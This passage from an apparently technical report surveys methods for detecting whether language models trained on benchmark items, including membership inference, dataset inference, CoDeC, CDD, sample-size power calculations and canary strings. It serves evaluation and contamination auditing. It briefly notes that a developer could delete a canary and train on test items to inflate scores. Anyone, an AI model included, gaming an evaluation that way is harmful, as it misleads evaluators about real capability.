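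Another proposal is to compare a published text with drafts that the author never released. This can fail because publication affects other texts. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not on the books, would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that it had trained on the books.

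This last objection matters less to an evaluator than to an author in court, who has to prove that the developer used one specific text. The evaluator wants to know whether the answer was in the training data in any form, so an answer quoted on a forum also counts as contamination. The makers of a new benchmark could also prepare a fair comparison by writing twice as many items as they need and publishing a random half. The attack's results on the unpublished half would then show how often it flags items of the same kind that were never public. It is too late to do this for a benchmark whose items are all public.

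Zhang, Das and colleagues do accept some evidence that a model was trained on a text, such as the model ranking a random canary string above other possible strings, or reproducing a long passage. Neither requires retraining the model, because anyone can calculate the probability that the canary would rank so high by chance, and a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage by chance.

### Pooling many passages

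One reply to these poor results is that the tested texts were too short. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combine weak evidence from many passages. They compute ten scores for each passage, including the loss and several versions of Min-K%, and merge them into one using a formula fitted to texts whose membership status they know. They then test whether the scores for a whole document or collection of documents differ from those for text known to be unseen.

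The table gives their AUCs for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the Pile.

| Amount of text | Scientific papers | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| One paragraph | 0.528 | 0.523 |
| One document | 0.697 | 0.560 |
| 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 |

Averaging works because random differences between passages tend to cancel out, while a consistent effect of training doesn't. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, an AUC of 0.53 for one passage would rise to about 0.77 for an average of 100 passages and 0.93 for an average of 400. But averaging only helps if there is some effect to detect. For GitHub code, neither the paragraph scores nor the scores for 500 documents were better than chance. Puerto and colleagues put the minimum needed at an AUC of about 0.51 per paragraph.

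In the OLMo 2 experiment, pooling 20 documents raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.990. Banaei and colleagues warn that this depends on well-matched unseen documents, since adding more documents doesn't cancel out a difference in subject or date. Pooling therefore makes the attack more sensitive, but the objection about false positives still applies.

Pooling results across items may show that a benchmark was in the training data, which is the aim of a related method called dataset inference, but it doesn't identify which items the model saw. Pooling within a single item helps only if the item contains a lot of text. A long CTF write-up might have enough, but a multiple-choice biology question is often only a sentence or two.

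Short items are easier to detect after fine-tuning than after pretraining, because the model trains on fewer examples and each has more influence. On a model fine-tuned on question-answering tasks, Puerto and colleagues got an AUC of 0.793 for single questions and 0.993 for sets of 20. An evaluator therefore has a better chance of finding out whether a developer fine-tuned on test questions than whether a web page was in the pretraining data.

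### Attacks that need only text

Most of these attacks need the probability that the model gives to each token of the test item, and many commercial services provide only the model's written output. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, get around this by sampling. They give the model the first half of a text and have it write the rest, usually 50 times. For each attempt they calculate

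coverage = (tokens of the real ending that lie in a matching run of at least L tokens) / (all tokens of the real ending).

The score is the highest coverage among the attempts. If the model often writes long stretches of the real ending, it has probably seen the text. This resembles extraction, where researchers try to get a model to reproduce training text, except that a partial match also counts.

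GPT-4's results again depended heavily on the comparison set. The AUC was 0.84 on a set that compared old Wikipedia articles with articles written after March 2024, but 0.57 on a harder set that compared old and new versions of the same articles. On the models trained on the Pile, where Hallinan and colleagues could use properly matched texts, the AUC was 0.53 to 0.54.

Janicki and Kanoulas (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, compared several attacks that use only a model's output, including one they introduced, on the same datasets. All had AUCs of about 0.5, which is close to chance. These attacks are the most practical for an outsider testing a commercial model, but the evidence that they work on single items is weak.

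### From membership to recall

A model might be unable to recall a write-up of MOTP, the Cybench challenge with the loosely compared one-time codes, even if a better attack proved that the write-up was in its training data.

Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to have been in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them had been. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to reproduce, the model would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of producing those tokens.

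The experiment showed no correlation between how easily LiRA detected a text and how easily the model could reproduce it. This is weak evidence about frontier models, since the model was small and had seen each text only once. No text was even close to reproducible, so there was also little variation in reproducibility to correlate with detection. But the experiment does show that training can lower the loss on a text enough to reveal that the model was trained on it, even when the model is far from able to recite it.

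Even if the model could recite the write-up, that wouldn't show that it captured the flag from memory. A membership attack tests only the text of the write-up, so it gives the same result whether the agent worked out the exploit or repeated the published commands. To find out which it did, an evaluator has to examine the attempt itself or change the server so that the published commands no longer work.

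## Statistical tests for a whole benchmark

Several tests pool the weak signals from a benchmark's items to find out whether a model trained on the benchmark. Most produce a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the model had never trained on the benchmark. A small p-value is therefore evidence of contamination. To calculate it, the evaluator has to know how an uncontaminated model would behave, and the tests differ mainly in how they establish that.

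### The order of the items

People usually download a benchmark as a file with the items in a fixed order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses that order to test whether a model has seen the file. The test assumes that the dataset is exchangeable, meaning that any other order would have been equally likely. A model that has never seen the file should then not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model that has memorized parts of the file may assign an item a higher probability when it follows the same item as in the published order.

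In the simplest version, the evaluator calculates the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and a much lower one would take an enormous amount of computation. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer to cut the file into consecutive pieces and shuffle the items within each piece. For piece i they calculate

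sᵢ = log-probability in the published order − average log-probability over the shuffled orders.

A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is further above zero than chance would explain.

To try this out, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which included between 1 and 100 copies of each of ten test sets. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ for every set with at least 10 copies. For the three sets with a single copy, it was between 0.16 and 0.48, which is no evidence that the model had trained on them. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

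The test needs no separate set of unseen items, because the shuffled orders serve as the comparison. But the benchmark's original order must be arbitrary. When Oren and colleagues ran the test on the 57 files that make up MMLU, it flagged 14 of them for either GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on biomedical papers. Duplicate questions or numbered items can cause such false alarms. Oren and colleagues recommend that the makers of new benchmarks shuffle the items before publication and announce that they did.

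The test also detects only copies of the benchmark file. Write-ups of Cybench challenges appear one at a time on different websites, so a model could memorize every flag without learning the order of the challenges. The test is better suited to WMDP's multiple-choice questions, though it still would not detect a forum post that discusses a few of them.

### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, compare the suspect items directly with items of the same kind that the model can't have seen, called the validation set. The evaluator, who also needs the model's token probabilities:

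1. splits the suspect set and the validation set into halves A and B;
2. calculates many membership scores, such as the loss and Min-K%, for the items in the A halves;
3. fits a linear formula that combines the scores to tell suspect items from validation items;
4. applies the formula to the B halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect items look more like training data.

A p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection. The fitting step is needed because no single attack worked on all 20 kinds of text that Maini and colleagues tried. The last step uses new items so that the formula can't do well merely by matching quirks of the items used to fit it. With 1,000 texts, the method detected training on every part of the Pile that the researchers tested, and it raised no false alarms when they compared two sets of unseen texts.

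The pooling method of Puerto and colleagues extends this one. It still uses the t-test for large collections, but for single documents with fewer than 30 passages it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks.

A suitable validation set is hard to find because few benchmarks come with unpublished items of the same age, style and difficulty. A difference in date can again look like a sign of training. Maini and colleagues found that Min-K% distinguished pre-2023 Wikipedia articles from newer ones with an AUC of about 0.7, even though the model had trained on neither group.

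### CoDeC

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) does without a validation set. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, calculate the average log-probability of each item x twice, once alone and once after another random item from the same benchmark:

Δ(x) = log-probability after the example − log-probability alone.

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If showing the model another item from the benchmark as an example makes 85 of 100 items less probable, the score is 85 percent. When the benchmark is unfamiliar, the example shows the model the format and vocabulary, which usually makes the next item easier to predict. A model trained on the benchmark has already learned both, and the example may interrupt a memorized sequence.

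Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80 percent as a warning sign. They also advise comparing several models on the same benchmark, because some unseen datasets with very diverse items score as high as 60 percent.

In the main experiment, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for the loss. The unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training cutoffs, so differences in date and type of text may explain part of this gap between seen and unseen datasets. A second experiment avoided that problem by fine-tuning four models on datasets from inside and outside their original training data. The CoDeC score rose above 90 percent every time.

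CoDeC is less good at showing what the model was trained on. Fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also raised the CoDeC score on MMLU questions the model had never seen, and Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove the benchmark was in the training data. A model trained on many CTF challenges might gain nothing from one more example, whether or not it had seen Cybench. CoDeC therefore seems to measure familiarity with a kind of test, and a model can be familiar with hacking challenges because it is good at them.

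About 100 items give a fairly stable score. With Cybench's 40 items, a score of 80 percent would have a standard error of about 6 points.

### CDD

All the tests so far need token probabilities. Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD), which Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generalization or Memorization*, needs only the model's answers. The evaluator gets one answer to a question at temperature 0 and then samples many more at a higher temperature, typically 50. The statistic is

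peakedness = (samples within 0.05 × l edits of the temperature-0 answer) / (all samples),

where l is the length of the longest answer in tokens, up to a maximum of 100, and an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. For long answers, a sample counts as close if it differs by at most five edits. CDD flags the question if peakedness is above 0.01, so one close match in 50 is enough. To judge a whole benchmark, the evaluator counts the flagged questions.

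CDD is based on the idea that a model working out a long answer will word it differently each time, while a model reciting one will keep producing the same text. This makes little sense for short answers, because a model with the knowledge to pick the correct option out of four should pick it every time. CDD therefore can't distinguish knowledge from recall on WMDP.

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned several models, some with about 7 billion parameters, on leaked programming or mathematics problems. CDD classified about 71 percent of cases correctly and did better than the loss-based methods they tried. Its AUC was 0.76 for programming and 0.85 for mathematics.

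Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, got very different results with models of 70 million to 410 million parameters. Sela varied how many weights the fine-tuning could change, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of GSM8K school mathematics problems that each detector classified correctly for the largest model, where guessing would give 50 percent. Perplexity is a rescaled version of the loss.

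| Weights trained | Copies of each leaked item | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| 6% | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 6% | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| All | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All | 10 | 96% | 100% |

Across three benchmarks, CDD did noticeably better than chance in 7 of 27 conditions, and perplexity did so in 26. CDD worked only when fine-tuning had made the model reproduce training answers almost word for word. One leaked problem was to work out how many crayons Martha has after losing half of her 18 and buying 20 more. A model that had trained on the problem ten times, with training that updated only the smallest set of weights, answered 42 and then 38. After full fine-tuning, the model gave the published solution, 29, in identical words each time.

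Sela counts the first case as a failure of CDD, which is right if the aim is to detect exposure. But that model hadn't memorized the answer, and it got the question wrong. An evaluator who wants to know whether recall raised the score may care more about the second case. A negative CDD result still doesn't rule out recall, because a model can memorize the one step it needs and word the rest differently each time. Sela also warns against assuming that the results hold for larger models, where even LoRA trains millions of weights.

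### An audit of the audits

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran dataset inference, CoDeC and a third method on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 outcomes (60 percent) were correct. Many outcomes repeat the same dataset with a different size of model, and an inconclusive CoDeC score counts as a failure. An evaluator therefore can't use the 40 percent failure rate as the error rate for a new case, and can learn more from the reasons for the failures.

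On matched texts from the Pile, dataset inference got 28 of 32 cases right with only 2,000 documents per dataset. The researchers then tried the method on OLMo 2, which was trained on the practice questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. They used each benchmark's test questions as the validation set. Dataset inference flagged the practice questions of all three benchmarks, for all three sizes of model. The false positives on MMLU and DROP probably came from differences in difficulty or style between the practice and test questions.

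This makes the test **invalid**, because its clean comparison items don't match the suspect items. An **underpowered** test has a fair comparison but too little data, or too weak a signal, to detect contamination reliably. Dataset inference may have been underpowered when Zarzecki and colleagues tested it on seven medical models. All seven had trained on the practice questions of MedQA-USMLE, a medical exam benchmark, and the method missed this in every one.

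The third method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, is an attempt to generate a validation set. A small language model trained on part of the benchmark writes artificial endings for the remaining texts. One classifier distinguishes real endings from artificial ones using only their text, while a second also uses membership scores from the suspect model. If the second classifier is more accurate, that is evidence that the suspect model was trained on the benchmark.

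With 2,000 texts per dataset, the artificial endings were poor. The text-only classifier had an AUC of up to 0.90, which left little for membership scores to add, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. It was right in 23 when the endings came from a generator trained on nearly all of each dataset. Zarzecki and colleagues call the method underpowered at the scale of a benchmark, but the shortage of data also makes the comparison unreliable. With 2,000 texts, the method flagged Hacker News posts that none of the models had seen.

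CoDeC gave similar scores to seen and unseen parts of the same dataset. In the Pile experiment it flagged all 32 cases, and half of those flags were wrong. An evaluator who relied on it could accuse a developer of training on the test when the developer had trained only on the practice questions, which is normal. Zarzecki and colleagues still find CoDeC useful for comparing many models on one benchmark to find outliers.

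### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers often train them first by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for each correct answer. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors, including the loss, Min-K%, LiRA and CDD, on such models.

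The researchers took six mathematics and science benchmarks and leaked half of the questions in each, along with solutions written by a stronger model. Outside evaluators wouldn't have those solutions, so the researchers applied the detectors to eight of the tested model's own responses to each question. The AUCs are for single questions, but tests that pool questions depend on the same signal.

In the first stage of the study, the leak happened during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. These are the averages for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters:

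| Reinforcement learning | Score without leak in fine-tuning | Score with leak | LiRA AUC | Loss AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| On other questions | 40.5% | 45.6% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Including the leaked questions | 39.7% | 45.0% | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The leak was fairly easy to detect at first, except with CDD, which had an AUC of 0.56. Reinforcement learning then removed much of the evidence of the leak but only part of the advantage it gave. After 156 training steps, far fewer than developers of advanced open models have used, detection with the loss or Min-K% was close to guessing.

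The leak stayed detectable when the researchers continued supervised fine-tuning on clean data instead, so forgetting doesn't explain the effect. They traced it to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how far a single update can move the model. The loss detector's AUC fell by 14 points with clipping and by 2 without it. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping mostly suppresses the influence of unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions. In their account, the model then learns from its more typical answers and becomes more confident on unseen questions, until they look like the seen ones. Their proof covers a simplified setting, but the experiments with and without clipping support their explanation.

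In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned four models that could already reason well on the leaked questions, as the last step of training. Scores rose by 3 to 12 points. No reinforcement learning followed that could have hidden the contamination, but LiRA's average AUC was still only 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the model, and CDD's was 0.50 to 0.56. The models' confidence had risen about as much on the unseen half of each benchmark as on the leaked half.

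Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned ways of reasoning that also apply to similar questions, rather than memorizing particular solutions. If so, part of the gain in score may reflect real skill at this kind of question. The rest would still mislead an evaluator, and these detectors can't separate the two parts.

Contamination can also happen during reinforcement learning. The last row of the table suggests that this may matter less, at least in short runs, since adding the benchmark questions at that stage didn't raise the score. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors perform close to chance on this kind of contamination. It introduces Self-Critique, a method that relies on the fact that a model's answers tend to become less varied after reinforcement learning. Self-Critique improved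 the AUC by up to 30 percent.

### How many items a test needs

When a test finds no contamination, the benchmark may be clean or the test may have been too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how to tell these apart in advance. They suppose that a model has seen a share α of a benchmark's items. If the detector's results follow the distribution P₀ for unseen items and P₁ for seen ones, a random item from the benchmark follows the mixture

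Q = (1 − α) × P₀ + α × P₁.

The difference between seen and unseen items is measured by ρ, where

ρ² = average of (P₁/P₀ − 1)² over unseen items.

If exposure leaves no trace, ρ is zero. With m items, everything depends on the product α × ρ × √m. When it is close to zero, no test can detect contamination more often than it raises false alarms. Because of the square root, detecting half the share of leaked items takes four times as many items. More precisely, for a test with a false positive rate of τ,

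power ≤ τ + ½ × √[(1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1],

where power is the probability of detecting contamination that is really there.

Suppose each of Cybench's 40 challenges had a 5 percent chance of having leaked, so two would leak on average, and that leaking shifted a challenge's normally distributed score by one standard deviation. Then no test with a 5 percent false positive rate could detect the contamination more than 27 percent of the time, however it combined the scores.

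For an actual detector, Shihab and colleagues replace ρ with its efficacy e, the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen items divided by the standard deviation on unseen items. The number of items needed for 80 percent power, with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, is roughly

m = [(1.645 + 0.842) / (α × e)]².

Suppose a quarter of the items have leaked and each leak raises the item's score by one standard deviation. The benchmark's average then rises by 0.25 standard deviations. If the evaluator knows the clean average exactly, the test flags the benchmark when its average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. For the test to flag the benchmark 80 percent of the time, the expected rise must be 0.842 standard errors above this threshold, or 2.487 in total. With m items, one standard error is 1/√m standard deviations, so 0.25 × √m must equal 2.487,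 which gives about 99 items.

Cybench has only 40 tasks, so the expected shift is 1.58 standard errors, and the test's power, its chance of detecting the contamination, is about 47 percent.

The next table, obtained by rearranging the formula, gives the smallest share of leaked items that a test could detect with 80 percent power. A shift of one standard deviation corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 on single items. Most attacks on large models do worse than this, so the table also includes a weaker detector.

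| Benchmark | Items | Detector with AUC 0.76 | Detector with AUC 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 39% | Impossible, even if every item leaked |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 11% | 31% |
| A test with 3,000 questions | 3,000 | 5% | 13% |

With an AUC of 0.53, detecting a leak of a quarter of the items would take about 8,700 of them.

Even these figures are optimistic. Scores vary more across a mixture of seen and unseen items than across unseen items alone, which raises the required number of items from 99 to about 105. Evaluators also rarely know the clean average exactly. If they estimate it from as many unseen items as there are in the benchmark, they need twice as many benchmark items and twice as many unseen ones. For Cybench, a comparison with 40 unpublished challenges would have a power of about 30 percent.

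The strength of the signal also depends on the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of reading-comprehension questions. Exact copies shifted the loss by about 1.0 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.7 and copies with reordered words by 0.4. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect. With a shift of 0.7, the test in the example would need about 200 items instead of 99.

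### What more items can't fix

Adding items makes a test more likely to detect a real leak, but it also makes a false positive more likely if the public and validation items differ for other reasons. Suppose nothing has leaked, but scores on the public items are 0.25 standard deviations higher than on the validation set because the public items are older or easier. A test with 99 items would falsely indicate contamination 80 percent of the time, the same rate at which it would detect the real leak in the example. With 500 items, it would give this false result almost every time.

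Such a false alarm could lead an evaluator to dismiss a real skill, while an underpowered test that finds nothing could make an inflated score look valid. Shihab and colleagues therefore recommend checking the comparison before the audit. If a classifier can tell the suspect items from the validation items using only their text, without the suspect model's output, the comparison isn't fair. Near-copies of an item, or 50 answers to the same question, should count as one item.

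They also recommend estimating the test's power beforehand, using items the model is known to have seen or not seen. Some of these items are for building the detector, others are for measuring how well it works, and a third group stays unused until the audit. A report of "no contamination found" would then include the share of leaked items that the test could have detected.

The simple formula underestimated the number of items needed when samples were small. In nine combinations of model and text that passed the text-only check, it gave only 54 to 86 percent of the items needed, and power was between 1 and 74 percent instead of the intended 80. Simulating the exact test on the known items worked better, with power between 79 and 92 percent in eight combinations. In the ninth, no sample size was large enough in the simulation. Cybench is small enough for the same problem to arise, so the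 estimate of 47 percent could well be too high.

Shihab and colleagues also devised a way to calculate a guaranteed minimum share of leaked items. With 512 items, the method never gave a figure above zero. It would need between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group to certify that 10 to 20 percent of a benchmark had leaked.

All of this depends on matched items that the model is known to have seen or not seen in training, which outsiders generally lack for a commercial model. Without them, or some further assumption, an evaluator can't estimate how much of the benchmark leaked or how large a leak the test would have missed.

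## Canary strings

Many of the tests described so far go wrong because they lack a fair comparison between seen and unseen text. People who publish a dataset can create one in advance by adding a random string. They could just as easily have picked any other string of the same form, so all the others serve as comparisons. Researchers call such a string a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. The word has two uses:

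- A **filter canary** marks documents so that developers can remove them from training data. The best-known example is the identifier in the files of BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests from 2022.
- A **measurement canary** is a random string that researchers put into training data on purpose, to find out how much a model memorizes.

People often confuse filter canaries with measurement canaries, partly because a failed filter canary becomes a kind of measurement canary. If developers don't remove the marked documents, the model may learn the string. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes the BIG-bench string only as a way to detect whether a model trained on the tests.

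### Measuring exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a standard measure for canaries. The researcher chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills it in at random and adds the result to the training data. After training, the researcher ranks every string that could have filled the format by the probability the model gives it. Then

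exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary).

Nine digits allow a billion possible strings, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. The table's last column gives the chance that the canary would rank at least this high if the model had never seen it.

| Rank of the canary | Exposure | Chance without training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
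| 1 million | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500 million | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 billion | 0 | Certain |

A researcher would typically see an exposure of 1 if the model had not memorized the canary, and each further point halves the probability of getting an exposure that high by chance.

Carlini and colleagues ran this experiment on a small network trained on financial news. The canary ranked first of the billion strings. The network gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. But the canary began with a 2, and the network's most probable first digit was 0, so choosing the most probable digit at each step would not have produced the canary. Exposure can therefore reveal that a model has memorized something it wouldn't normally output.

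Ranking a billion strings takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compare the canary with a random sample instead. With a sample of 1,000 strings, exposure can't go above about 10. To estimate higher values, Carlini and colleagues fitted a curve to the sampled log-probabilities and extrapolated.

They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Even a canary they inserted 10,000 times among about a billion training sequences reached an exposure of only 10. That is clear evidence of some memorization, but the exposure was far too low for their methods to recover the string.

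### Canaries that understate memorization

Developers have used measurement canaries to argue that their models memorize little, while outside researchers keep extracting training text from similar models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang et al., 2025) suggests that the type of canary explains much of this discrepancy. Extraction attacks find whatever the model memorized best, but developers usually choose random tokens as canaries, and these aren't necessarily easy to memorize.

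Panda and colleagues designed canaries to be easier to detect. Each was an ordinary piece of text followed by a one-token secret. In one version, they chose the secret from the rarest tokens in the training data, so that a model would be unlikely to predict it unless it had trained on the canary. They fine-tuned models on data containing 1,000 canaries, then classified a canary as seen in training if the model's loss on it fell below a threshold. On a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, the best design let them detect 49.6 percent of the canaries at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for the earlier approach.

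The higher figure shows that a developer who tests only random strings could miss most of the memorization that a better test would detect. Because these canaries are a deliberate worst case, it doesn't follow that the model had memorized half of its training data.

The surrounding text can matter even more. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' queries by topic. Each canary was a query with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference number, and the model had to repeat the number in its reply. The researchers left the number in the query in one version and blanked it out in the other. They then measured exposure with the number hidden, so the model had to recall it.

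With 10,000 possible numbers, the highest possible exposure is 13.3. The median exposure reached this maximum by 16 repetitions when the number was blanked out of the training queries, but stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions when the queries contained it. In the latter case, the model had learned to copy the number from the query, and it copied a substituted number just as readily.

A CTF flag is usually more like the blanked-out number, because nothing in the challenge description determines it. A developer who measured memorization with canaries that the model can copy from the query could wrongly conclude that the model wouldn't memorize flags. The experiment covered only fine-tuning, where the model isn't trained to predict the query. In pretraining, it would also have to predict the number's first appearance, so the difference between the two kinds of canary may be smaller.

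Schwarzschild and colleagues also found large effects from two other choices:

- **Other canaries.** Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times. In training runs that also included canaries with more repetitions, the median reached the maximum.
- **Timing.** With a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each update, moving eight repetitions from the first fifth of training to the last raised the median from 3.7 to 13.3. With a learning rate that shrank during training, the same move lowered it from 8.8 to 1.3.

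The effect of timing complicates the earlier finding from the Hubble models that items seen late in training are retained best. It also means that a result such as "four copies leave no trace" applies only to the training setup that produced it.

### The BIG-bench string

BIG-bench put the same identifier in every task and asked developers to filter out any document that contained it. Other benchmarks adopted the idea, and many included the BIG-bench string in their own longer canaries so that developers filtering for that string would also remove benchmarks they had never heard of.

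The filtering has often failed. Alice Blair, in *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, lists five models that have reproduced the string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The first report was about GPT-4's base model, the version before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, also produced the string after a few leading questions. These tests were informal and included no models released after late 2025, so they don't show whether the frontier models of 2026 can reproduce the string.

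Some BIG-bench tasks had got into GPT-4's training data, which gave OpenAI a better reason to leave the benchmark out of the model's published results than the one usually repeated from the newsletter *Latent Space*. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) repeats the newsletter's claim that OpenAI left it out because GPT-4 had memorized the benchmark's canary string.

Claude Opus 4.5 is the most puzzling case, because Anthropic says it filtered for the string. It describes three filters in the model's system card. The first removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The second, for longer tests, removed documents that shared more than 40 percent of their 20-token sequences with a test. The third removed documents, or whole collections of related documents, that contained the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research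 Center.

Blair doesn't think Anthropic's public statements are enough to work out how the string got through. One guess is that some pages break the string across lines or drop its hyphens, so an exact search would miss it. Another is that the model learned the string from text written by other models.

### The dispute over Google's filtering

The explanation for Gemini 3 Pro is simpler. Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company doesn't filter by canary. Instead, it removes training documents that contain the text of benchmark questions.

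Blair argues that searching for benchmark questions is weaker than filtering by canary string, because it lets in several kinds of text that a canary filter could easily catch. Google can't search for questions from a benchmark it hasn't thought to include. Blair also worries that the search would miss blog posts showing a model's reasoning on test problems, and discussions of a single answer, such as ornithologists debating a benchmark item about hummingbirds.

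Orr replied that Google's method is stronger. It should catch both the reasoning and the hummingbird debate, with or without a canary, as long as they include the question. He conceded that it isn't perfect and said he would use both methods if the decision were his. In *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also favours using both, because a document with the canary may contain useful information about a test without being a copy of it.

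The disagreement is therefore mostly about which method is better on its own. Orr is probably right about well-known benchmarks, because people who discuss a question rarely paste in the canary. Blair is also right about unknown benchmarks, and this point matters especially for dangerous-capability evaluations. A government institute may not want to give a developer the text of its hacking or biology tests, and the developer can't search for text it doesn't have. But the institute can put a canary in its files and tell the developer to exclude any document that contains it, without revealing the questions.

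Both methods can miss rewritten items, such as the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on rephrased items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level on the test.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5's training data still contained rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, along with official solutions and model-written answers, after all three filters. One clue was a problem where the model's working led to 60,671 but it wrote down the correct answer, 237. Anthropic now suggests attaching canaries to tests and to any published model responses.

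The main drawback of filtering by canary is that it also removes harmless documents that mention the string. These are a tiny part of the web, so the loss is probably small.

### What reproduction shows

The BIG-bench string has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allow more than 10³⁶ possibilities, so no model could guess it. A model that reproduces the string without looking it up must have trained on text that contained it, but this is only weak evidence that it trained on the test items, as the table shows.

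| What the training data contained | Could the model learn the string? | Did it see BIG-bench items? |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench files with the string | Yes | Yes |
| A blog post that quotes the string | Yes | No |
| Another benchmark with the same string | Yes | No |
| Copies or translations without the string | No | Yes |

An unexpected canary in a model's output is a strong sign that the model memorized that string, but it doesn't show that the model failed to generalize, because a model can memorize a string and also be good at the tasks. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) therefore goes too far in treating such a canary as a strong sign that the model memorized training data "rather than learning to generalize".

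The string is also much easier to memorize than the test questions. It appears in more than 200 BIG-bench tasks, in other benchmarks and in online discussions, whereas a given question may appear only once or twice. In the experiments with copies of the MATH test, models that had seen up to 10 copies solved hardly any more problems than models that had seen none. A model could therefore recite the string without having memorized any of the answers.

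**Failure to reproduce the string** is weak evidence that the training data was clean. The model may have memorized the string too weakly to reproduce it, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt. In one informal test, GPT-4o mini recognized the benchmark when the prompt contained "BIG-bench", but described a nonexistent test suite when the prompt contained "BIG-BENCH". Testers also have to turn off web search, or the model may look the string up.

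The items can also reach the training data without the string. Someone may paste a question into a forum, convert the files to a format that drops the header, or translate the items into another language. Angulo and colleagues count all of these as direct contamination, because the model still sees the item. A developer who wanted a higher score could also delete the string, removing that evidence of contamination, and train on the items.

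A canary can't protect material that was public before the benchmark existed. Cybench's challenges come from earlier competitions, so contestants could publish write-ups before the Cybench canary existed. The code fixes behind SWE-bench Verified were also already online. Angulo and colleagues describe a related problem in expert fields such as cybersecurity and clinical genomics, where people write test items from published reports. Even if the items stay private, the reports containing the answers may be in the training data.

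**Shared strings** make filtering easier but make it harder to detect which benchmark leaked. If a cyber benchmark and a poetry benchmark both carry the BIG-bench string, a model that recites it could have learned it from either one. A benchmark's makers can avoid this by including both the shared string, for filters, and a random string of their own that appears nowhere else.

An evaluator with access to token probabilities could then test the second string using Carlini and colleagues' method, which would rank its probability against those of 999 random alternatives in the same place in the file. If the string wasn't in the training data, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This test needs no unpublished questions and can detect a string that the model has memorized too weakly to reproduce. It works only if the string isn't quoted elsewhere, such as in a blog post.

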